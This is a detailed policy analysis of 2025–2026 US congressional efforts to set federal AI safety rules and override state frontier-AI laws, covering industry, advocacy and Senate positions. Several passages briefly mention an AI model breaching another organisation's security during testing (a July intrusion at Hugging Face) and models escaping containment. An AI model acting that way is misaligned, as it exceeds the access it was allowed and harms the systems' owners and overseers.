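### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again in late 2025 with the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress almost always passes it. Republicans dropped the attempt after state lawmakers, parents' groups, unions and members of their own party opposed it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites The Hill's report that Thune called the measure "controversial".

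On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing his science and technology office to recommend legislation that would override state laws in conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He also said he would withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration judged to hinder American dominance in AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration could pressure states but still needed Congress to override their laws.

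By June 2026 the White House was working on preemption with Blackburn. The package would include national rules on children's safety and AI imitations of real people, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), and her spokesperson denied that it was "blanket pre-emption". Her position had changed less than it seems, because in 2025 she had complained that Congress was taking away state protections without having passed any of its own.

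### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that proposed a different exchange. It would impose safety duties on frontier developers and bar states from regulating model development for three years.

The safety duties would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes the main ones. Developers would have to publish a framework explaining how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, including those from models they used only internally. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check compliance twice a year.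 Developers would have 15 days to report a safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk, and violations could cost them up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, ten times the limit Congress set for its predecessor in 2024.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. They could not require tests before release, for example, but could still regulate how people used AI, as Insurance Journal reported. IAPP concluded that state laws on use and deployment could continue to spread. The boundary between development and use would be hard to draw. A state law against chatbots that encourage suicide is about use, but a developer might have to train the model differently to comply.

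Accounts conflict on how the draft would have affected state frontier laws. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", and Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the draft would not have overridden Illinois's bill. Trahan's office is the better source because she was one of the two lead sponsors.

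State attorneys general could have enforced the federal standards, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner. Some Democrats and safety groups opposed the preemption clause. So did Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, who called federal preemption a "non-starter".

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would override new state duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but not state powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to BillTrack50. Listing these subjects gives companies and courts a clearer boundary than the word "development" does. The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

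In mid-September, Roll Call still described the preemption as lasting three years. The bill was then before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending.

### What the states had passed by September 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their plans for preventing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns (Bloomberg Government, *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor*, 2025). They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million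 per violation. The law does not require models to pass a test, and it does not let the state block a model.

Newsom added two laws on auditing shortly before September 10, 2026, according to LaCasse. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. LaCasse gives a date of January 1, 2028, probably the agency's deadline. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to keep unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut down their models, which SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required.

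New York's law, the RAISE Act, is similar to SB 53. Before either bill became law, Fitzgerald wrote in *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* that both states were trying to prevent disasters with dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it was not yet in force during the senators' negotiations.

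Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models, the Washington Examiner reported. Under the Illinois constitution, a bill must reach the governor within 30 days of passage and becomes law 60 days later unless the governor vetoes it, so without a veto SB 315 would have become law by the end of August. Trahan's office grouped Illinois with California and New York when it argued that standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection belonged at the federal level.

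### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually argue first that complying with many different laws is costly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz in 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), which campaigns against preemption, acknowledged that preemption could in principle make rules consistent and compliance simpler.

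For frontier safety, however, companies faced about three overlapping sets of rules. California's law lets the state accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least roughly equivalent. The costs also fall mainly on large companies. If ten states each added $1 million a year in paperwork, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance, and the leading companies would spend a far smaller share. The burden would be much heavier if states began to require different tests or give contradictory orders.

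A better argument for having Congress decide is that a developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so one large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, including people who have no vote there. States also lack the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. These are good reasons for Congress to regulate weapons risks itself, but weaker reasons to cancel a state law that only makes a company publish its safety plans.

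### The case against giving up state laws

Opponents fear that the bill would replace enforceable state rules with federal ones that nobody enforces. Under the reported draft, enforcement would depend on a commerce secretary who answers to Trump, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If preemption took effect and the secretary did nothing, developers could have fewer obligations than before.

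Congress could reduce this danger by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duty, as Obernolte and Trahan proposed. This would help only if federal officials could not take over a case and then drop it.

A time limit is another common answer, because it forces Congress to revisit the matter. But Congress can make a temporary ban permanent. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. Under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, states could have regulated again after three years, but CAISI, the federal office that licensed the auditors, would have lost its authority at the same time.

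The best reply to the opponents is that the state laws are fairly weak. They mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and a company can publish a poor safety plan and still comply. Federal tests and the power to stop a dangerous model would protect Californians better than another published plan. Giving up some state rules could be a good trade for the risks those federal powers would cover.

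### Why preemption depended on the federal duties

The value of that trade depended on parts of the draft that the senators had not settled. States would have lost little by giving up their own rules on the same risks if the bill had included a firm duty of care, government testing and a usable blocking power. If the negotiators had weakened those provisions but kept the preemption clause, the result would have been closer to the 2025 moratorium, though it would have affected far fewer laws. Roll Call reported that Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak.

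This made it hard to settle preemption separately. Any concession to companies on testing or blocking gave Democrats less in exchange for giving up the state laws, while narrowing the preemption clause gave companies less reason to accept the new duties.

Congress could have let state rules lapse only after the Commerce Department had issued standards and had the staff to apply them. It could also have allowed exceptions, as the Clean Air Act does for cars. That law generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may then copy.

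The preemption clause also had to match the scope of the federal duties. California's SB 53 covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, whereas the draft's duty may have covered only products. If so, and if the preemption clause covered every state rule on the same risks, Congress would have cancelled California's rules on internal use without replacing them.

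## Seeking the support of AI companies and safety groups

The senators' trade between federal duties and state laws needed some acceptance outside Congress. AI companies and safety groups were already sending comments on the unpublished text to Senate staff by September 10, according to Gold, who did not name the companies or groups.

### Why drafters share an unpublished text

Congressional staff rarely know in detail how a company trains and tests its models, so they can easily write a deadline that no developer can meet or a definition that doesn't cover the models they have in mind. Outside readers catch such mistakes early, when sponsors can easily correct them. Some sponsors publish a discussion draft for this purpose, as Obernolte and Trahan did in June. LawAI described their text as a way to start a conversation and get feedback. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune kept their draft private,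 so they could change it without appearing to back down, but independent experts without a copy could not check it.

Besides suggesting corrections, a frontier developer can endorse a bill, which helps persuade undecided senators that it is workable. Even a company's silence makes a bill easier to support. A company that dislikes the text can lobby against it or pay for campaign advertising. Safety groups have less money, but their approval can reassure Democrats that a bill does not unduly favor the industry, and their opposition can make voting for it embarrassing.

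Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, described this bargaining from a company's side in a post on X on December 7. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article from the technology desk of the news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), includes a Chinese translation of the whole post. Amodei wrote that in 2024 Anthropic judged SB 1047, the California safety bill, almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral. He spent weeks on the text, sketched alternative versions and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Other companies still found the amended bill too strict, and Newsom vetoed it. The next year, according to Amodei, SB 53's author had to compromise so that one large company besides Anthropic would stay neutral.

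Amodei's account is favourable to Anthropic, and Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, saying that SB 1047 singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. But if Amodei is even partly right about how much a large company's neutrality matters, the three senators had good reason to want the support of at least one frontier developer.

### OpenAI's call for a law

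OpenAI made its public offer on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. He wanted common testing requirements, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. He wrote that the rules should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and should not become a way to restrict models that anyone can download. LaCasse, citing Punchbowl News, reported that OpenAI also emailed a number of congressional offices that day, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation".

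Lehane wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He did not mention the three senators' draft, so the negotiators could not count on the company's support for it. He also wrote that governments should agree on when AI development must slow down or stop, but did not say who could order a company to stop or what evidence they would need.

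He proposed that if a model gets past another organisation's security during development or testing and reaches protected systems, its developer should have to notify the victim promptly in writing. This rule would have covered the July intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents with models that a company uses only internally.

OpenAI had a policy on state laws that it called "reverse federalism", in which states agree on similar rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company's June blueprint proposed building a federal framework on the California, New York and Illinois laws, with a stronger CAISI to enforce it. Semafor reported that Altman promoted the blueprint on Capitol Hill that month, meeting Johnson, Schumer and Sanders, among others. The idea appeared again in July, when Lehane (2026) argued in *The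 US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the states were moving towards a common baseline.

In his September post, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, including the two on auditing and assessment that Newsom signed. He wrote that states should continue to act "until Congress acts" and that harmonising their rules should not freeze them. But he did not say whether a state could still pass stricter rules once a federal law was in place, which was the main question for the draft's preemption clause.

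The negotiators had some reason to be cautious about OpenAI. In April it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection extended to harm from biological and nuclear weapons made with an AI model's help, and that Anthropic opposed the bill. Such a law would prevent lawsuits that could reinforce a federal duty of care.

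Lehane said OpenAI had changed its mind about some bills because models had recently become much more capable. That reason is plausible, and the company endorsed bills in California, but it did not publicly endorse the Senate draft.

### Anthropic's position before the leak

Anthropic had long said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but it endorsed SB 53, explaining that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that on June 10, 2026, the company told Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also asked for mandatory independent tests of the most powerful models. Its proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, would let the government block dangerous deployments, so on this point Anthropic had publicly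 gone further than Lehane would in September.

Anthropic also differed from much of the industry at the state level. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported a split over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. By September, OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts too, according to Lehane. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted that Amodei published an essay that month urging the industry to slow AI development.

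Anthropic also had a commercial interest in how a blocking power would work. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know how easily the government could take its main product off the market. The Commerce Department had effectively taken one of Anthropic's models off the market in June. The company may have both feared abuse of the power and wanted to protect its revenue, and its objections alone do not show which concern mattered more.

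### The leaked bill and the reaction

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been offering lawmakers its own confidential draft bill. The article relied on three unnamed people, but an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and defended its contents as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's draft is therefore good evidence of what the company was asking for, although it is separate from the senators' draft.

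Under the bill, only a federal court could block a model, and only on narrow grounds. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Stanciuc reported that the bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave those on child safety and civil rights in force.

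The evaluators drew some of the sharpest criticism because they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. The rule on payments would not prevent this, since a developer could pay an evaluator in full for a harsh report and hire a more lenient one the next time.

Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would also override many state rules, only a new act of Congress could make the requirements stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system able to "evolve in time". Hashim said the bill was also written to stop state courts and legislatures from suspending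 a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

Hashim considered some parts of the bill better than the FRONTIER Act, namely its provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automating AI research. All three would have been relevant to the July intrusion or to the dangers Coxon described.

The bill is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier work in the states. In his December post, Amodei said the company had played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country. Hashim listed that law among those the bill would have overridden. Anthropic could defend overriding it if the federal replacement were clearly stronger, as the company had demanded in June, but the critics' objections to the evaluators and the missing standards suggest that the replacement was not.

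Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced, the new text would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the damage thresholds and that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that the government never uses the power.

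Cimino also wrote that the court procedure would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This seems to conflict with the clause Stanciuc described, which bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Anthropic meant to leave export controls alone, the bill needed an explicit exception.

Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was offering a weak bill as a template as late as September, when it should have been asking for much more, so better wording would not have satisfied him. People often judge later proposals in a negotiation against the first text. An office that started from Anthropic's bill might have seen a licence for evaluators as a concession by the company instead of a minimum. On October 20, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

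Amodei went further than Cimino in December. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, that his team had made it look too much like a complete bill, and that its preemption language was too broad. He had not read the document, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reported. He took responsibility for the mistakes but said Anthropic's views had not changed.

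In the translation published by 凤凰网科技, he says the document was not even meant as a first draft of a full AI safety law. This is a much more modest description than Anthropic's spokesperson gave in October. Both statements can be true, since a company can believe in a set of policies and still regard the text as unfinished. But a Senate office that received it had little reason to treat it as anything less than what Anthropic wanted Congress to pass.

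Amodei promised to support internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, and evaluators inside companies with access similar to an employee's in future bills. He also favoured waiting periods to slow AI systems' development of their own successors, and a power to block models on safety grounds. He wrote that federal law should mainly set a floor for the states. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write another bill, so lawmakers may have to judge these promises by which bills it endorses.

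### Other companies, investors and political money

Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have no position on record about the Senate draft. Gold's report does not establish whether any of them were among the frontier labs that sent comments. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House's voluntary accord at the end of September. A company can sign such a promise because it supports regulation or because it hopes to avoid a law, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they viewed the bill.

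The main trade associations and investors did not publicly endorse or oppose the draft either. Caleb Max, the head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, told Semafor in June that he increasingly thought Congress would not pass an AI law that year, though he believed one could pass if Trump endorsed a framework and put some effort behind it. He was speaking about AI legislation generally, three months before the public learned of the draft.

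David Sacks, a technology investor, warned that a proposed computing threshold for AI safeguards could place a heavier burden on small companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes. The draft might have addressed this objection if it covered only the most capable models, but the negotiators had not published a definition.

Both sides also put money into politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee backing candidates who favour lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its early donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

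Neither group took a recorded position on the draft. Their spending could still affect the talks, because senators facing election had to consider which group might pay for advertisements in the next campaign. Brockman's donations were his own and do not establish OpenAI's position, but they make the company's public support for strict rules less convincing to sceptics.

### The safety coalition's minimum demands

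A coalition of 20 organisations set out its conditions in the September 16 letter to Thune and Schumer. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group. Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly.

ARI (2026) and the other signatories called their demands "the minimum threshold" for a federal framework. They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation, and a federal law that would let states add stricter rules.

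The reported draft only partly met these demands. It included a legal duty and government auditors, which went well beyond the voluntary arrangements the groups criticised. But the duty was to take reasonable steps, not to meet specific standards, and no report said that every covered model would need an independent evaluation. The clearest conflict was over state laws, because the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their rules on some risks.

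The groups did not say they would oppose a bill that failed to meet their conditions. They may have wanted to leave room for a deal, since real testing and blocking powers could have justified some loss of state authority. But calling their conditions a minimum made it harder for them to accept such a deal without appearing to give in.

Political funding also connects the coalition to Anthropic, because Brad Carson, ARI's president, co-founded Public First. But the letter differs from the company's bill. The groups wanted government standards, which the bill left out, and full freedom for states to go further, which the bill would have limited. Encode signed the letter, and a month later its general counsel, Calvin, was among the bill's harshest critics.

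The table sets the main public positions beside the reported draft.

| | The Senate draft, as reported | OpenAI, June to September | Anthropic's leaked bill | The coalition letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Duty to take reasonable steps | Mandatory rules based on capability | No standards set by Commerce | Binding standards set by government |
| Testing | With government experts | Common tests and independent assessment | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Compulsory independent evaluation |
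| Stopping a model | By the government, subject to challenge in court | Agreed limits, with no procedure given | By court order only | No specific demand |
| State laws | Overridden for certain risks | Used as the basis for national rules | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Kept, with federal law as a floor |

OpenAI's position left the most room for agreement, largely because it was the least specific. Anthropic and the coalition had both committed to positions on points the senators were still debating. A stronger blocking power would have moved the draft further from Anthropic's bill, and a broader preemption clause would have reduced the draft's support in the coalition.

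### Anthropic's reported part in the delay

In late October, unnamed sources told Punchbowl News that disagreements with Anthropic had put a near agreement on hold. According to Newsquawk, the company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems and objected to the Commerce Department's injunction power.

The sources could have been Senate aides, lobbyists for Anthropic or a rival, or people from safety groups. An aide might prefer to blame a company rather than a senator, and a competitor might enjoy embarrassing Anthropic. The story came out about a week after the leak, when people were especially ready to believe that Anthropic had weakened a safety bill. These are reasons to want a second source, though they don't make the account false.

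Newsquawk's summary includes no reply from Anthropic or the senators. Amodei's December post discusses the company's work on state and federal legislation at length but does not mention the Senate talks. He was answering a broader criticism of Anthropic's political record, so the omission is not an admission.

The two positions attributed to Anthropic are believable because they match its other statements. Cimino wrote in October that common federal standards made sense for the public disclosure of testing. A disclosure requirement would have filled a gap in the draft, which let the commerce secretary request proof of reasonable precautions but, as far as was reported, did not require companies to publish it. If the bill also overrode state disclosure rules, Americans could have known less about these models than before. The requirement Anthropic sought would have applied to Anthropic too,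 but the company already published reports on its models' risks and would have had less new work to do than a more secretive competitor.

Anthropic's own bill would have let a court stop a model after release, so the company cannot have opposed every injunction. It may have objected to how long an order could last, or to allowing orders on grounds broader than imminent catastrophe, the condition set in its own bill.

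In his December post, Amodei favored a court procedure because an agency that must persuade a judge has to collect good evidence. An agency that can block any model it likes, he argued, doesn't need a rigorous process and may end up approving models too easily. This is a reasonable argument for court review, but it does not justify a standard so strict that an agency with good evidence still loses.

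The claim that these objections stopped the bill is harder to support. It partly fits the September reports, because a bill did seem close to introduction and the disagreements Gold then reported could have included one about the injunction power.

But those reports do not blame Anthropic. When the talks stalled at the end of September, Cruz said that the parties had not yet agreed. His explanation would be misleading if only a company's objections remained unsettled. Both accounts could still be true if one party took up Anthropic's objections and the other rejected them, or if Cruz meant the whole committee and not just the three negotiators.

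Newsquawk also does not say when the disagreement with Anthropic took place. A disagreement in September could help explain why the senators missed their expected date. One in October would explain why they failed to revive the talks, but not why the talks stalled.

Anthropic's own bill may have been part of the disagreement. Cimino said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices working on these issues, but he did not name them. If any of the three senators' offices received it, their staff would have had a competing bill that gave Commerce less power than the senators' did. Politico did not report that any of them received it, so this is a guess.

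Anthropic could not stop the three senators from introducing a bill. They could have gone ahead without its approval and sought OpenAI's support, since Lehane had asked Congress not to "let the perfect become the enemy of the good". If they did wait for Anthropic, they chose to give its objections that much weight.

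## Finding enough votes in a divided Congress

Even with Anthropic's endorsement, the three senators would have needed 60 votes to end debate on their bill. The 2024 election gave Republicans 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47, counting Sanders and Angus King of Maine, the independents who caucus with them. On those numbers, a bill that every Republican supported would have needed seven votes from the Democratic side.

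### The votes the bill needed

The bill would have needed one more Democratic vote for each Republican who opposed it. The table counts the two independents as Democrats.

| Republicans against ending debate | Democratic votes needed | Share of the 47 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15% |
| 10 | 17 | 36% |
| 20 | 27 | 57% |
| 30 | 37 | 79% |
| 40 | 47 | 100% |

An absence would have had the same effect as a no vote, because the cloture rule requires three-fifths of all senators in office, however many vote. Campaigning senators often miss votes in the weeks before an election.

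All 47 Democrats and 13 Republicans could have supplied the 60 votes needed to end debate, but majority leaders rarely give floor time to a bill that most of their own party opposes. Thune therefore probably needed at least 27 of his 53 Republicans. With 27, he would also have needed 33 Democrats.

Congress has passed contested bills with this kind of support. Solender recalled several from 2021 and 2022, including the first major gun safety law in decades. Fifteen Republican senators joined all 50 Democrats to pass that law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. That law had the backing of a united majority party and its president, but in 2026 the majority party was divided and the president opposed new rules.

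In the House, the schedule was a bigger obstacle than the vote count. Republicans won 220 seats in 2024 and Democrats won 215, so with every seat full, a united Democratic party would have needed only three Republicans to pass a bill. But Johnson decided what came to a vote, and he had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, according to Solender.

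House members can force a vote without the Speaker's support through a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures. A bill usually has to spend 30 legislative days (roughly, days on which the House meets) in committee first. A Senate bill that arrived in December would have run out of time.

If Trump had vetoed the bill, supporters would have needed 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, assuming that everyone voted. Even with every Democrat, they would have needed 20 Republicans in the Senate and 75 in the House. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, to enact the annual defense bill, completing the override on January 1, 2021, two days before that Congress ended. An AI safety bill lacked the defense bill's record of passing with support from both parties every year for about six decades.

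### Members who wanted no law, or not yet

Democrats generally favoured stricter rules than Republicans, but members disagreed widely within each party too, as Touchberry (2026) wrote in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*. Republicans disagreed even about whether AI posed a danger.

On September 14 Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry and that China would do nothing to hold AI back. In the post, which Solender quoted, he also complained that Google wanted to build a large plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

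Little of this applied to the draft. A duty to take reasonable steps would be unlikely to bankrupt companies that could afford to train frontier models, and OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules five days earlier. Trump's better argument, quoted in Roll Call, was that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over these companies. The administration had shown that power in June when it used export controls against Anthropic, but the confusion that followed is a reason to put clear limits in a statute.

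Johnson also thought the industry's warnings were overstated. According to Roll Call, he said companies could slow down if they wanted to, and that the country could not accept a moratorium on AI development because it would lose its edge to China. This was a fair objection to Sanders's proposed pause, but the three senators were not proposing a moratorium.

At the end of the month, Johnson gave reporters another reason, according to Duball. He said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was hard to reach. Rapid progress is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to oppose a general duty of care.

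Other Republicans talked mainly about the calendar. Barrasso doubted that anything would reach a vote, and his doubt deserves more weight than an ordinary senator's because counting votes was his job as the party's whip. Rick Scott of Florida listed unfinished work on the budget and election security, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) took the remark from an Associated Press survey of members. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's resignation.

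Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but wanted the industry to act first. He called for "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which companies would work out how to regulate themselves and what they needed from government to punish those that broke the rules. Congress could then turn some of those rules into law. Two weeks later he suggested a certification similar to international quality management standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

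Certification of that kind mostly checks whether a company has a sound process and follows it. A developer could pass by testing every model carefully and recording the results, even if one was alarming. To prevent that, somebody would have to decide which results were unacceptable, and Tillis wanted companies to make the first attempt.

### Members who wanted binding rules

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a bill on September 16 that would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, Stanciuc reported. This modest requirement could appeal to Republicans who distrust regulators, because it doesn't need an agency to judge whether a model is safe. But a company could still choose not to use the mechanism. The Lieu–Moran bill addresses this by also letting the government order a shutdown.

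Hawley wanted the government to check AI models for dangers before their release. In a letter to congressional leaders, he and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their Energy Department testing bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. On September 29 Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory national security tests before a model is deployed. Roll Call reported that he also planned a bill on AI companies' legal liability.

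Hawley was much closer to Cantwell than to Johnson on testing. Roll Call reported that at least one Republican, Hawley, favoured mandatory tests. Blackburn's discussion draft also included them, so there were at least two.

Sanders went furthest, with a bill that would ban superintelligence, and he also wanted to pause AI development. The draft would have let companies keep building more capable models unless the government found a particular one unsafe. Supporters of a ban can argue that a test before release comes too late for a system that can escape during training. But a ban needs a legal test for superintelligence that officials can apply before anyone has built one. A pause avoids this problem, but it would also stop work on models that pose no catastrophic risk.

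His allies didn't all come from the left. On September 15 he and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, appeared at a Washington event called the Pro-Human AI Assembly, according to Roll Call. Trahan also appeared and said her own bill should "just be the start". This shared concern could make AI safety less partisan, but it did not produce votes for the draft. A senator who wanted a ban might have accepted a duty of care as a first step, or rejected it for giving the companies legal cover to continue.

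Cantwell remained outside the talks and asked for strong federal standards with independent testing. In the House, the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of the party's efforts on AI, although some Democrats opposed her bill's limits on state laws. Ro Khanna of California had his own five-step plan. Solender reported that Lieu had privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan committee on AI if the party won the House. As the minority, House Democrats could not schedule a vote on any of these ideas.

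No count of likely votes for the draft became public, but at least seven Republican senators had backed some form of AI safety legislation by late September: Thune, Cruz, Hawley, Blackburn, Kennedy, Young and Tillis, who wanted the industry to go first. If all seven had supported the draft, it would still have needed six more Republicans and every Democrat. The seven also disagreed with one another. Young's bill relied on voluntary standards, while Hawley wanted compulsory tests, so a change that attracted one could have put off the other.

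### Warner's request on September 29

On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 without a recorded vote (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). He had planned to do so five days earlier (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Cruz objected, which was enough to block the bill.

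The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call reported these terms and noted that the bill did not yet have a number.

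Under the 45-day rule, a company that gave the board a model on October 1 could release it on November 15 at the earliest. That is 15 days longer than the 30 days that Trump's June order allowed for voluntary tests, and developers would have to take part. The wait would give the board time to find a problem, but Roll Call's account does not say whether the board could then forbid the release or would have to rely on penalties for breaking its standards.

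Neither the blocking power in the reported draft nor a rule tied to release would have prevented the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The bill's security controls might have helped if the board had applied them to testing inside companies.

Warner told the Senate that he had made the bill "as pared down as possible". He argued that if Congress failed on safety, it might also fail on other AI problems, such as the effects on workers. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies preparing some of the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of shareholder value. Andy Kim of New Jersey, another Democrat, said the bill could be part of a "comprehensive approach". He cited the incidents that companies had recently disclosed and the steps some had taken in response.

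Cruz said he shared the concern about AI safety and was still working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risk. He objected that Warner's bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He more likely meant the courts than outside evaluators, because he offered judges as an alternative to officials.

Cruz may have objected because Warner's board would have written binding technical standards, and he had opposed mandatory federal standards in 2024. His objection is still a little surprising, since the draft he was negotiating reportedly let the commerce secretary demand proof from developers and send in auditors, though no report said it let Commerce write binding technical standards.

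He also said that a federal standard had to address the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", which implies that Warner's bill did not override those laws. For Cruz, passing the bill would have meant accepting the federal duties Democrats wanted without getting preemption in return.

His last objection was to the procedure. Congress should not pass AI laws "hastily or in a closed manner", he told the Senate, according to Roll Call. He was right that unanimous consent would have skipped hearings, amendments and a markup for a bill that would set up a new regulator. But his own talks were no more open, since the text under discussion was unpublished.

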